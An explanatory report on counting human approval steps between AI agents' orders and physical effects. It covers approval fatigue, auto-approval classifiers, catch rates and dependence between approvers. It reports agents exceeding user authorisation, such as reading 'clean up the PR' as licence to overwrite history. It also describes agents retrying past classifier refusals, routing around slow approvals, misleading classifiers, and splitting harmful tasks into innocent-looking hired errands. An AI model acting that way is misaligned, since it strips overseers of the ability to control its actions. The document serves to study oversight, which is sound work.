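# Indicators of how many human steps stand between an AI decision and its physical effect

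## How to count the human steps in a task

Some people argue that failures of advanced AI would leave long warning times, because an AI system's orders become physical events only through people, paperwork and slow processes. Whether that is still true depends partly on how many human steps remain. A human step is a point between an AI system's decision and its physical effect at which a person must act for the process to continue. Two careful people can count five steps and zero steps in the same purchase because they had different effects in mind, followed different routes, or disagreed over whether a budget someone signed in January approves an order in June. A usable count needs a rule for settling each of these differences.

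The procedure runs as follows.

1. Fix the physical effect. "The agent buys a part" will not do, since a purchase is an entry in a database. "The new part is turning inside pump 3" will. Fix the starting point as well: the moment at which the agent (an AI system that acts through tools, for instance by placing orders or sending commands to machines) issues the order.
2. List every route from that moment to that effect which the agent's accounts, tools and budget leave open, including routes that nobody designed for the purpose.
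3. Walk along each route and mark the human steps. The test is to imagine that the person has fallen asleep. If the chain stops, there is a human step at that point. If it goes on, there is none.
4. Classify each step and, for every approval without which the chain cannot proceed, note what enforces it and who could remove it.
5. Report the number of informed approvals (steps at which a person can see what the order will do and can refuse it) on the route that has the fewest, and the same number for the usual route. Put the other human steps beside both.

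A count of human steps applies to one installation, not to a model in general. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) analyze a configured system with four parts: the model, the "harness" (the software around it that handles tools, credentials, cost limits and approval gates), the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. They want to explain why the same model performs differently in different settings, but the same unit suits counting human steps because approval gates are part of the harness. A count is therefore valid only for one harness on one date, and a new tool or a higher spending limit makes it out of date.

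No list of routes is complete, but a missing route can only make the reported minimum too high, never too low. If investigators find ten routes and the lowest number of informed approvals on any of them is one, an eleventh route could lower the minimum to zero but could not raise it to two. A reported minimum of zero is therefore more reliable than a reported minimum of two, provided that somebody has checked that the route with zero approvals works.

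### Why the average misleads

Suppose 95 of every 100 orders at a company pass through two informed approvals and the other five pass through none. The average, 1.9 approvals per order, is useful for deciding how many approvers to employ. It is also a fair guide to safety as long as failures are unrelated to the route an order takes, as with a misread digit, which is equally likely on either route.

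An average of the human steps on each route, weighted by past behaviour, stops being a guide once the agent picks the route. If the agent starts to send everything through the unapproved route, the average falls to zero even though nobody has changed a rule. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's site that sets out five degrees of autonomy, describes the most autonomous kind of agent as one that works on an obstacle until it finds a solution, or changes its approach to avoid it. An approval that takes two days is such an obstacle, so an agent of that kind could end up on the unapproved route without any malice, in the ordinary course of finishing its work.

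A loosely worded effect ("a part arrives") will almost always have some route without approvals, so the minimum would be zero at nearly every organisation and carry no information. The first two stages address this by defining the effect tightly, including its scale (one part or a thousand), and by admitting only routes that this agent can take with the credentials it holds today. If the minimum is still zero, there is a route without approvals that the agent could actually take. The figure for the usual route, printed next to the minimum, shows how far ordinary practice differs.

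If several routes tie for the fewest informed approvals, the sensible choice is the one with the fewest human steps of any kind. That route is often, but not always, the fastest, since a route without approvals can still include slow transport, such as shipping by boat.

### Approvals, labour, and what holds an approval in place

An approval is informed only if the person can see what they are approving and can refuse it. An approval that lacks either condition is uninformed. A clerk who releases payments and sees only a supplier number and a sum can block an order but cannot tell a harmless part from a dangerous one. A shift operator may see everything but be unable to refuse because the only button on the screen reads "acknowledge". Labour steps are a separate category, in which a person machines, carries or installs something without being asked to judge the order.

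Refusal needs a strict reading, because it has to stop the chain. If an agent can take a rejected request to a second manager, the first manager's "no" costs it some time and nothing else. Two managers who must both sign make two steps. Two managers either of whom may sign make one, and for the minimum it is the more lenient manager who matters. (Whether people who can see and refuse do in fact catch bad orders is a separate question, which only approval records can answer.)

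Approvals also differ in how quickly they can disappear. The weakest depend on a default setting. Sazabi's *RentAHuman*, a page of product documentation, explains how to give the company's agent tools to hire and pay people through an online marketplace. A read-only toggle on each connection and a switch for each tool control whether the agent can post jobs and release money, so someone can remove the safeguard with a click. A company rule lasts until a manager changes it or staff in a hurry stop following it. The second case is more likely to mislead someone counting the steps, because the rule is still in the handbook.

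A technical lock stops both hurried staff and the agent from bypassing an approval, as long as the software has no hole and nobody with administrator rights removes the lock. A single software update can remove it. Law is usually the slowest to change, but a statute does not halt an order by itself. It works through penalties and through the locks and rules that firms build to comply. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat the EU's AI Act and its data protection regulation as hard limits on agents in public administration, because they reserve some decisions for people. Somebody still has to build the pause at which the official decides. An approval backed by both a law and a lock is much sturdier than one backed by either alone, so the record should list every support an approval has and who has the power to remove each.

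### An invented example: the pump part

In a made-up example, a waterworks runs an agent that monitors vibration readings and orders spare parts. An impeller (the wheel that drives water through a pump) is wearing out, and the agent orders a custom replacement. The physical effect is the new impeller turning in the pump. Usually, five people have to act before that happens.

| Human step on the usual route | Class | What enforces the approval | What would remove the step |
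|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's engineer reads the drawing and the pump's working pressure, takes or declines the job, sets a price | Informed approval | Supplier's company rule | Automatic quoting |
| Waterworks' purchasing engineer reads drawing, purpose and price, then signs | Informed approval | Company rule, with a lock in the purchasing software | A standing spending limit |
| Machinist makes the impeller | Labour step | – | A stocked part |
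| Driver delivers it | Labour step | – | Nothing at present |
| Fitter installs it and restarts the pump | Labour step | – | Nothing at present |

Three ordinary changes then create a route with no human approvals. The waterworks' finance director, to avoid signing routine orders, lets the agent spend up to 2,000 euros per order. The supplier installs software that prices a job directly from the drawing. The supplier also starts stocking this impeller in an automated warehouse because it has sold well. On the new route, the only people involved are a driver and a fitter, who add two labour steps but no approval. The count for this effect changes from "two informed approvals on every known route" to "zero at the minimum, two on the usual route". If most orders move to the new route, the second figure also falls to zero.

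The spending limit and the quoting software together remove both approvals but leave a machinist at the lathe. The stocked part removes only labour, although it probably shortens the delivery most. Someone who tracked only the total number of human steps would see it fall from five to three and then to two, and could miss that every step that mattered for consent was gone once the total reached three.

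No one at the waterworks decided to remove both approvals. One of them belonged to another firm, which had no reason to tell its customers about its new quoting software. Steps outside the organisation can disappear without notice, and the only defence is to repeat the count regularly and ask suppliers about the human steps on their side.

An experienced fitter may see that the impeller is wrong and decline to install it. Installation is still a labour step, because nobody asked the fitter for a judgement and the chain does not depend on one. If the waterworks kept the pump's controls locked until a fitter had compared the part with the pump's specification and signed a test sheet, the minimum would rise to one on every route, since every part has to be installed however it was bought. A check at the purchasing desk covers only the routes that go through that desk. If an organisation can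 require only one informed approval, it should probably put it at the last point that all the routes share.

### Hard cases

Standing authorisations, in which one signature covers many later orders, are the hardest to count. The best test is whether the signatory could have described, when signing, what a particular order would do. Permission to replace the same filter in the same pump every quarter meets this test. Permission to buy "parts up to 2,000 euros" does not, so that signature counts as zero informed approvals for every order under it. Dividing one signature by a thousand orders to get 0.001 approvals per order would be meaningless. The signature still limits damage, so the record should give the ceiling per order, the total ceiling, the permitted suppliers and the expiry date.

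Such authorisations are already in use, and some are broad. Andon Labs, a company that lets agents run small businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco by signing a three-year lease and giving an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and the instruction to make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna then chose the stock, prices and opening hours. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports one result in its headline. Such authorisations are also becoming standard for payments between programs. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a scheme in which an agent requests a paid service, the service replies with a price, and the agent's wallet software pays if the request is within preset spending limits. Developers could add a screen where a person accepts or declines each payment,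 but the scheme works without one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a general shift as autonomy rises, from a human who decides, to a human who controls a gate for a whole class of actions, to a human who oversees a fleet of agents and has a kill switch. Only the first arrangement is sure to count as informed human approval of a single order.

A person may approve a long plan once, for example by reading forty lines and pressing "go". This counts as informed approval of the physical effects that the plan states clearly enough for the person to foresee, and it lapses where the agent departs from the plan. If the software lets the agent revise the plan without asking again, the person has given a standing authorisation, regardless of the button's label. Some designs do not ask for approval at all. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the second most autonomous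 kind of agent shows the user its plan purely for transparency and carries on.

Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which always stops the work at a predetermined step, from an escalation, in which the agent judges that it has reached its limits and calls a person. Checkpoints count towards the minimum number of human steps, but escalations do not, because on the route with the fewest approvals the agent never judges that it needs help. An escalation helps when the agent knows it is unsure, but it gives no protection when the agent is confidently wrong.

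An agent can also hire people to carry out a task. Since early February 2026, agents have been able to do this through a marketplace named RentAHuman, where they connect through ordinary programming interfaces, search profiles, post jobs and pay. RentAHuman claims on its home page to have more than 787,000 profiles, and it invites customers to choose a worker themselves or leave the choice to their agent. Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces setup instructions that let an agent either register on its own or link to a human operator, so the operator is optional too.

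The evidence that AI agents hire people for physical tasks is mixed. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site at its launch as probably a gimmick, and the reporter for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. But Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was low and paid a person to bring more. The company's own profile, Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, lists an AI-managed laundromat among its deployments.

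In one of two studies that have counted the listings, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 that were publicly visible on 20 February. They found that 99 of them (32.7%) were posted through software channels rather than the website. That figure is a lower bound on automated posting, because a program can also post through the website by controlling a browser. People can use the software channels too, so the figure is not a count of agents acting alone. The home page then advertised 12,049 "bounties" (the site's word for paid jobs), but they explain that this was the number of worker places in the 303 listings, some of which sought hundreds of people for the same small favour on social media. The "more than 11,000 job ads" that Semafor passed on that month probably came from the same counter.

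YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. One rival site had a single listing and another had none, and both were still almost empty when checked again in August. After he removed advertisements and other non-tasks, 378 (48.5%) of the remaining 779 listings called for action in the physical world. Only 72 carried a label naming an agent or bot as the requester. These came from 20 display names, and nobody verifies the labels. More than half of the 779 had already been cancelled. Both studies looked at advertisements, so neither shows how many errands people completed. The route exists, but it seems little used, and much of that use may come from human customers. This is enough for the minimum, because a route counts if it works for the effect in question, however few orders use it.

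A hired stranger is a labour step. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see the task but not its purpose, and have no reliable way to tell whether a person or a program is hiring them. In February, RentAHuman's requester field read "human" for 300 of the 303 listings, including every one that had arrived through software. A worker can turn down an errand that looks wrong, but this does not stop the chain, because the agent can offer the errand to the next profile. An agent can also split a bad task into errands that each look innocent. The only review in RentAHuman's process comes after the physical effect has happened, when the customer checks the proof and releases the payment.

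In the pump example, such a stranger could replace the driver and fetch the impeller from the supplier's counter without changing the count. Replacing the fitter would be harder, because someone would have to open the waterworks' gate, and that person would be an approver, probably an uninformed one.

The same rule applies to employees whom an agent recruits. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents at Andon Labs' businesses post vacancies, screen applicants, interview them by telephone and make offers. A founder speaks of zero human "decision-makers", but people still do the physical work, and their contracts are with Andon Labs itself. When Luna, one of the agents, recommended dismissing a worker, people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, as The Next Web also reports. People therefore gave informed approval for the dismissal, whereas Luna chose the shop's stock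 on its own. The number of human steps can differ between effects even for the same agent in the same shop, so the effect has to be specified first.

An AI reviewer that replaces a person is not a human step, so the count falls by one when a company makes the swap. The count shows where events must wait for people, and a reviewer that answers in half a second gives nobody time to notice anything. The AI reviewer may well be more attentive than the employee it replaced, so the record should have a separate column for automated checks. It may also share the agent's mistakes. Zhu and Cai name correlated failure among the drawbacks of organising several agents into one system. Product descriptions can be misleading here. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines a "user" as a human or another AI, so a system with a "user as approver" can satisfy the definition with no person in it.

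The last case is a person who can halt the action but need not act. Under the sleeping test, this person is not a human step, because the chain continues while they sleep. An order that proceeds after thirty minutes unless somebody objects has no human step either, even if the company calls this approval. A control that an operator must press every thirty minutes to keep a machine running does count as a human step, though perhaps an uninformed one. People with off-switches matter a great deal, but they should be counted in a separate measurement of how long it takes to notice a bad order and stop it. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and counting the button as an approval would repeat that mistake.

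### Why autonomy levels do not give the count

One cannot read the number of human steps off an existing scale, although there are many. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back, through the car industry's levels of driving automation, to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts the published scales for today's agents by whether they grade how well the agent performs tasks, what role the agent plays towards the user, or what role the user plays towards the agent.

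*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs everything, at level 2 a collaborator, and at level 3 a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, lacks a password, or needs a signature for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) instead grades how much accountability an organisation will accept, on five levels from "hands on" to "mind off", and predicts that most real applications will stay within the lower three.

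These scales suit their purpose of helping developers and companies decide how closely a user should work with an agent, but they don't reliably show how many human steps precede a physical effect. In the waterworks example, the agent is at level 4 before the finance director's decision because it needs a signature to buy. With a limit of 2,000 euros it is still at level 4, because it needs a signature for larger purchases, but the purchasing engineer is no longer on the route to the impeller. A human step can also remain when the agent is at level 5, with no user involvement. If a level 5 agent ran purchasing and the supplier's engineer stayed in post, the usual route would still include one informed approval, from a person who is not the agent's user and has never heard of the agent. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) makes the related criticism that this literature focuses on the agent and its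 immediate user, when the person who set the level or answers for the consequences may be somebody else.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* concedes part of this. A safety framework might rate a level 5 agent as riskier than a level 4 agent because only the level 5 agent earns money on its own, but the risks are similar if the level 4 agent lacks only one simple approval. The paper proposes an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and user involvement is then added round by round until the agent reaches a required success rate. This measures how much help an agent needs, whereas counting human steps measures the consent and labour that a route requires. Either can be high while the other is low, and the combination to watch for is an agent that needs no help on a route that requires no consent.

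Safin and Balta come closer because they add a second axis, also with five levels, for what the agent can affect. It runs from reasoning over supplied text to final submissions, changes to official records and payments. They also stress that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. But their axis ends at the payment or the record, and in the waterworks example the steps involving the lorry and the spanner come after that. Zhu and Cai drop the single ladder and describe systems by delegated authority, persistence over time and how directly their actions touch the world. These are good things to look at, but they don't produce a number.

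The scales and their surveys can supply the first part of each route. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded 45 items for each of 30 widely used agents, including approval requirements, emergency stops and the autonomy level. They worked from public documents, demonstrations and letters from developers, ran no experiments, and found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Anyone counting human steps can start with the approvals the index documents for a product and check them against the settings in the installation, but then has to trace what happens to the order after it leaves the building.

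## What approval records show and how often approvals stop a bad order

The number of informed approvals on a route shows how many people could refuse an order, but not how often they would refuse a bad one. The count is the same whether approvers read every line or press "yes" out of habit. Most of the evidence on this difference comes from companies that make coding agents, because approvals in their products are clicks that the software can log. Applying the results to purchases or machines takes some guesswork.

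### How often a person is involved

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which other firms' software uses its Claude models. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message. The study also follows whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Because privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying records, Claude classified them.

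In the sample of calls, 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share with a person in the loop fell from 87% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

The 73% figure is an upper bound. When Anthropic's staff checked the labels by hand, they found that Claude sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported that no one was involved. Involvement also requires much less than informed approval, since someone steering a conversation may not have seen the particular action, let alone agreed to it.

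Other errors could push the figure either way. The researchers had to judge each call separately because they could not link calls into workflows. If a customer's staff check the result afterwards, people have more control than the figure suggests. Some actions may also be simulated. One group of calls concerned moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, which would be a physical effect, but Anthropic has no reliable way to tell whether any container moved. Sampling by call also gives most weight to agents that make many calls, and nearly half of the sample was software engineering.

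The two headline figures do not show whether people were involved in the irreversible actions, though they look reassuring together. Among the 27% of calls with no apparent person involved, the irreversible share could be anywhere from zero to about 3%, depending on how many of the irreversible calls fell in that group. A monitoring body would want the share of irreversible actions that had an informed approval, which neither figure gives. Irreversibility is also judged one call at a time. When the waterworks' agent orders an impeller, the call would probably count as reversible because the order can still be cancelled that afternoon, even though it eventually leads to a part turning in a pump.

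Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch on full auto-approval, which authorises in advance everything the agent does next. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rose from 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) to around 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

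That reading is plausible, but other explanations also fit the data. The curve for auto-approval covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was a very heavy user and may have differed from the rest from the start. People also interrupted for different reasons. In 32% of cases they supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A rise in interruptions therefore shows that people are present, but not that they stop harmful actions.

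Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers a later approval, the review of finished code. Its sample is 230 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that agents wrote and that projects accepted between 7 May and 5 June 2026. A human reviewer was on record for 55.7% of them. The share ranged from 87.5% for Cursor to 33.3% for Claude Code, but 230 cases spread over at least six agents are too few to rank the agents. Someone may also have read a change before accepting it without filing a review. The sample contains only accepted changes, so it cannot show how often reviewers refuse one.

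### Why a 93% acceptance rate is not a miss rate

Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most requests are harmless and a good approver should accept them, so this figure does not show how often users approve bad orders.

If an agent makes 10,000 requests and ten are bad, a perfect approver refuses only those ten and accepts 99.9%. An approver who accepts 93% refuses 700 requests, which may include all ten bad ones or none of them.

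In symbols, let *b* be the share of requests that are bad, *d* the chance that the approver catches a bad one, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the approver refuses anyway (because the agent has misunderstood the task, say, or the user has changed their mind). Then

refusal rate = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

The refusal rate is 7%, and the other three quantities are unknown. If one request in a thousand is bad, an approver who catches every bad request must refuse 6.9% of the harmless ones to reach 7% overall, while an approver who catches none must refuse 7.0%. Both have the same acceptance rate, so nobody could use that rate in an approval log to tell them apart. The refusal rate would set a useful limit on the share of bad requests caught only if more than 7% of requests were bad, because some of them must then have been approved.

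A high acceptance rate is still a warning, because someone who has seen dozens of harmless requests in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe the same thing among Cursor users, who stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

Fatigue also leads people to remove approvals. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that some users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, respond to frequent prompts by switching to a mode with no enforced limits, while others write broad exceptions. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which lets the agent run nearly any program it can write in that language without human approval.

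### Measuring what people miss

User studies give a rough idea of how people perform when the agent is wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a large technology firm to supervise a web-browsing agent on three tasks at once. The participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read a log of its steps. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts at ordering a pizza, five of ten at collecting recipes, and ten of twelve at working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log that listed three items when the cart held only two.

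These figures don't measure how often people miss dangerous orders. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes cause errors, the stakes were low, and one participant noticed a mistake and chose to accept it. But participants accepted wrong results about half the time even though they knew someone was watching them.

A later study, again with twelve participants, tested an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. With samples this small, these effect sizes are rough. Still, an organisation that introduced such an interface could see review times fall and confidence rise, and wrongly conclude that oversight had improved.

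The direct way to measure misses is to plant bad requests among the real ones and see how many the approver refuses. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call these planted errors canaries. Because the number of planted requests is known, the share refused gives an estimate of the catch rate *d*. An approver who catches all of 30 planted requests could still be missing up to about one in ten bad requests, and estimating a catch rate near one half to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100. The planted requests also have to resemble the bad orders an agent would really produce; otherwise the test measures how well the approver spots fakes.

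Records of ordinary approvals can supply cheaper signs.

- Approval latency, the time between the appearance of a request and the click, can expose a review that never took place. Nobody reads a forty-line script in two seconds. A long delay proves much less, since the approver may have been at lunch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay level, or that fail to grow as the agent's work becomes more complex.
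- Edits are good evidence of attention. An approver who changes a quantity from 100 to 10 before signing has read the order.
- A falling rejection rate is ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or the approver may have stopped objecting. Planted requests can separate the two explanations.
- Requests for more information should become more common as the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues propose this measure themselves, on the reasoning that a reviewer who no longer asks questions has probably stopped reviewing.

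All of these measures are employee surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people adapt to them. If a manager rewards long review times, approvers will leave the review window open longer than they need to.

Some of this may become part of formal assurance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes that banks make testable claims about each agent they deploy. If all of an agent's material actions need approval, the approver would have to be shown the specific resource that the action will affect, which is close to the definition of an informed approval. A claim about the agent's degree of autonomy would fail if the approval logs showed "reflexive acceptance", so habitual approvals would not count.

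### When a classifier replaces the approver

Agent companies have responded to approval fatigue by handing most approvals to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each action before it runs. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the feature in Codex, describes this arrangement as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The swap gives the agent no new permissions, but it lowers the count of human steps by one.

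Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the scale with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a closed area where the agent may work freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The classifier approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, so a person was interrupted three times instead of 720.

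| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review | Cursor's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions blocked | 0.4% of harmless actions | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| Share of bad actions caught | 83% of 52 real cases; 94.3% of 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach; 99.3% of synthetic hijacking attempts | None given by Gomes and McPeak |
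| When a person is asked | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total | 3 times in 10,000 actions | At least once in about 7% of chats |

The columns can't be compared directly, because each company used its own test cases and its own rules for what reaches the classifier. The 83% is probably the most informative entry, because it comes from real incidents in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 incidents, or about nine. With so few cases, a standard 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (the pull request), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

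The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set leaves out bad actions that nobody noticed, including some that approvers let through, so it cannot show how a classifier compares with ordinary, tired approvers. Anthropic says that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and that it should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. It is a clear gain for someone who had already switched all the prompts off.

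A classifier's refusal also does less than that of a person who ends the matter, because in all three products the refusal goes back to the agent, which may try something else. If the agent could submit the same bad action *m* times, and the classifier independently caught each attempt with probability *d*, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − *d*^*m*. With a catch rate of 83% and three attempts, that chance is 43%. The real figure is probably well below this, because verdicts on the same action mostly agree and Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block. But verdicts do vary. During testing, Gomes and McPeak looked for cases that the classifier allowed on some runs and blocked on others, and tightened the rules where they found them. The limits on repeated refusals at Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore an important part of the safeguard.

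Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled their classifier into approving commands. They also warn that a model that strategically hides its intentions could submit a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the classifier doesn't check. A human approver could be fooled by the same request, so this is no argument for returning to manual approval. But the catch rates in the table apply to overeager and hijacked agents, and are weak evidence about deceptive ones.

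Usability limits the catch rate as well. OpenAI also has a model that automatically reviews every pull request within the company. Its developers accepted a modestly lower catch rate to keep it usable, reasoning that people bypass a slow or noisy safeguard.

### Several approvals in a row

If a bad order has to pass *n* approvals, and approval *i* catches it with probability *d*ᵢ, the chance that it passes them all is

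(1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₙ)

On a route without approvals, every bad order passes. If three approvals each catch half of all bad orders and fail independently, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of bad orders pass.

Approvals seldom fail independently. The second approver sees the first one's signature and checks less carefully. Approvers can also miss the same orders without influencing each other. Suppose half of all bad orders are obvious and the other half look normal on the screen. Every approver catches all of the obvious ones and none of the others, so each catches half. Three approvals in a row then let through 50% of bad orders, the same as one. For the formula to hold in general, *d*ᵢ has to be the chance that approval *i* catches a bad order that every earlier approval has missed, and those are the difficult orders.

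Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades. Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, known by its report number NUREG/CR-1278, sets out a method for estimating human error in power plants. It distinguishes five levels of dependence between one action and the next, from zero to complete. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine its five equations into one. If a person working independently would fail with probability *k*, then after the previous person has failed the probability becomes

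*a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

where *a* is the degree of dependence. The handbook sets *a* at 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1 for the five levels. At high dependence, with *a* = 1/2, the expression simplifies to (1 + *k*)/2. An approver who would miss half of all bad orders when working independently misses 75% of those that the previous approver missed. Three such approvals let through 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 28%.

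| Dependence between approvals | Bad orders that pass three approvals, each catching 50% | Bad orders that pass three approvals, each catching 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| Low | 13.8% | 0.2% |
| Moderate | 16.3% | 0.5% |
| High | 28.1% | 3.0% |
| Complete | 50% | 10% |

The right-hand column shows that high dependence roughly doubles the number of bad orders that get past mediocre approvers, but multiplies the number that get past good approvers by thirty. An organisation with three excellent approvers who all read the same summary might believe that one bad order in a thousand passes, when the true figure is three in a hundred. Under high dependence, an additional approver can at best halve the number of bad orders that still get through, however good that person is.

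These percentages are less precise than they look. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for its values of *a* and recommended that later researchers revise them, yet engineers have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park tried to estimate *a* from experiments in which student operators started up a simulated reactor. They obtained values from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions, but each value was based on only one or two runs, out of 12 to 16, in which both actions failed. Over that range, three approvals that would each catch half of bad orders on their own would together let through 18% to 50% of them. Starting a reactor is also a different job from approving an agent's purchases. The calculation is most useful for testing how much a safety claim depends on assuming that approvals fail independently.

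In its newer method, published in May 2021, the US nuclear regulator (NRC) asks how the failure of one action changes the context of the next. In approvals, a first signature changes what the second approver sees, and perhaps how much they think is left for them to do.

Hospitals have long relied on a second person to check medicines. Human Reliability (2024) summarises a 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, which found insufficient evidence that double checking leads to fewer errors or less harm than single checking. This does not prove that second checks are useless. The result may partly reflect the fact that "double check" covers two different practices. In an independent check, two people verify the medicine separately. In a primed check, the first person shares information that can bias the second. Approval software that displays "already approved by" above the button produces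 primed checks. Hiding the first decision until the second approver has recorded their own would avoid this and take almost no effort.

### When engineers count a person as a safeguard

Process-safety engineers, who design protection for chemical plants, usually count a human response as a safeguard only if the person gets a clear signal, knows from training and a written procedure what to do, and has the means and enough time to do it. The person must also not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the problem or on the other safeguards, and somebody must be able to test the response and audit the records.

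In its guidance on failures of digital control systems, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows credit for a manual action if there is sufficient margin between the time available and the time required. Engineers calculate the time available from the physics of the plant and the time required from an analysis of the human task. A margin below 30 minutes needs a more detailed justification.

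Many approvals of agents' orders would fail the independence condition. In the waterworks example, the supplier's engineer and the purchasing engineer both read the drawing. If the agent prepared it and entered the wrong working pressure, that error could mislead both. They count as two informed approvals, but in the formula they are equivalent to something closer to one. An independent source, such as the pump manufacturer's data sheet, would help the second approver more than a third colleague with the same drawing would.

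The time condition affects approvers and observers differently. A mandatory approval holds the order until someone decides, so the approver can be careless or hurried but not too late. An observer who may interrupt an agent has to notice the problem and act before the effect occurs. If the time margin were too small, engineers would not count the observer as a safeguard, however attentive they were.

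### The dispute over required approvals

Mitchell and colleagues argue that when people supervise agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. They argue that users of agents have to follow long plans and dense logs that appear faster than anyone can read them, while losing the skills needed to judge them. They also describe a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents learn to write smooth summaries.

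In its study of autonomy, Anthropic draws a different lesson from experienced users, who approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. It argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety, and that what matters is whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells the agents that such a rule would slow down, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and the evidence on approval fatigue supports at least the first claim.

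The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since neither wants people to approve everything. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reserving sign-offs for decisions that need human judgement, grouping related actions into one review, and giving people breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without the agent. The disagreement is over whether people who mostly watch will still be able to step in. Anthropic cites the rise in interruptions as evidence that they can. Mitchell and colleagues cite decades of automation research in which people who move from doing to watching lose track of the situation. Their position paper includes no experiment of its own, and some of its evidence on AI comes from early studies and users' own reports.

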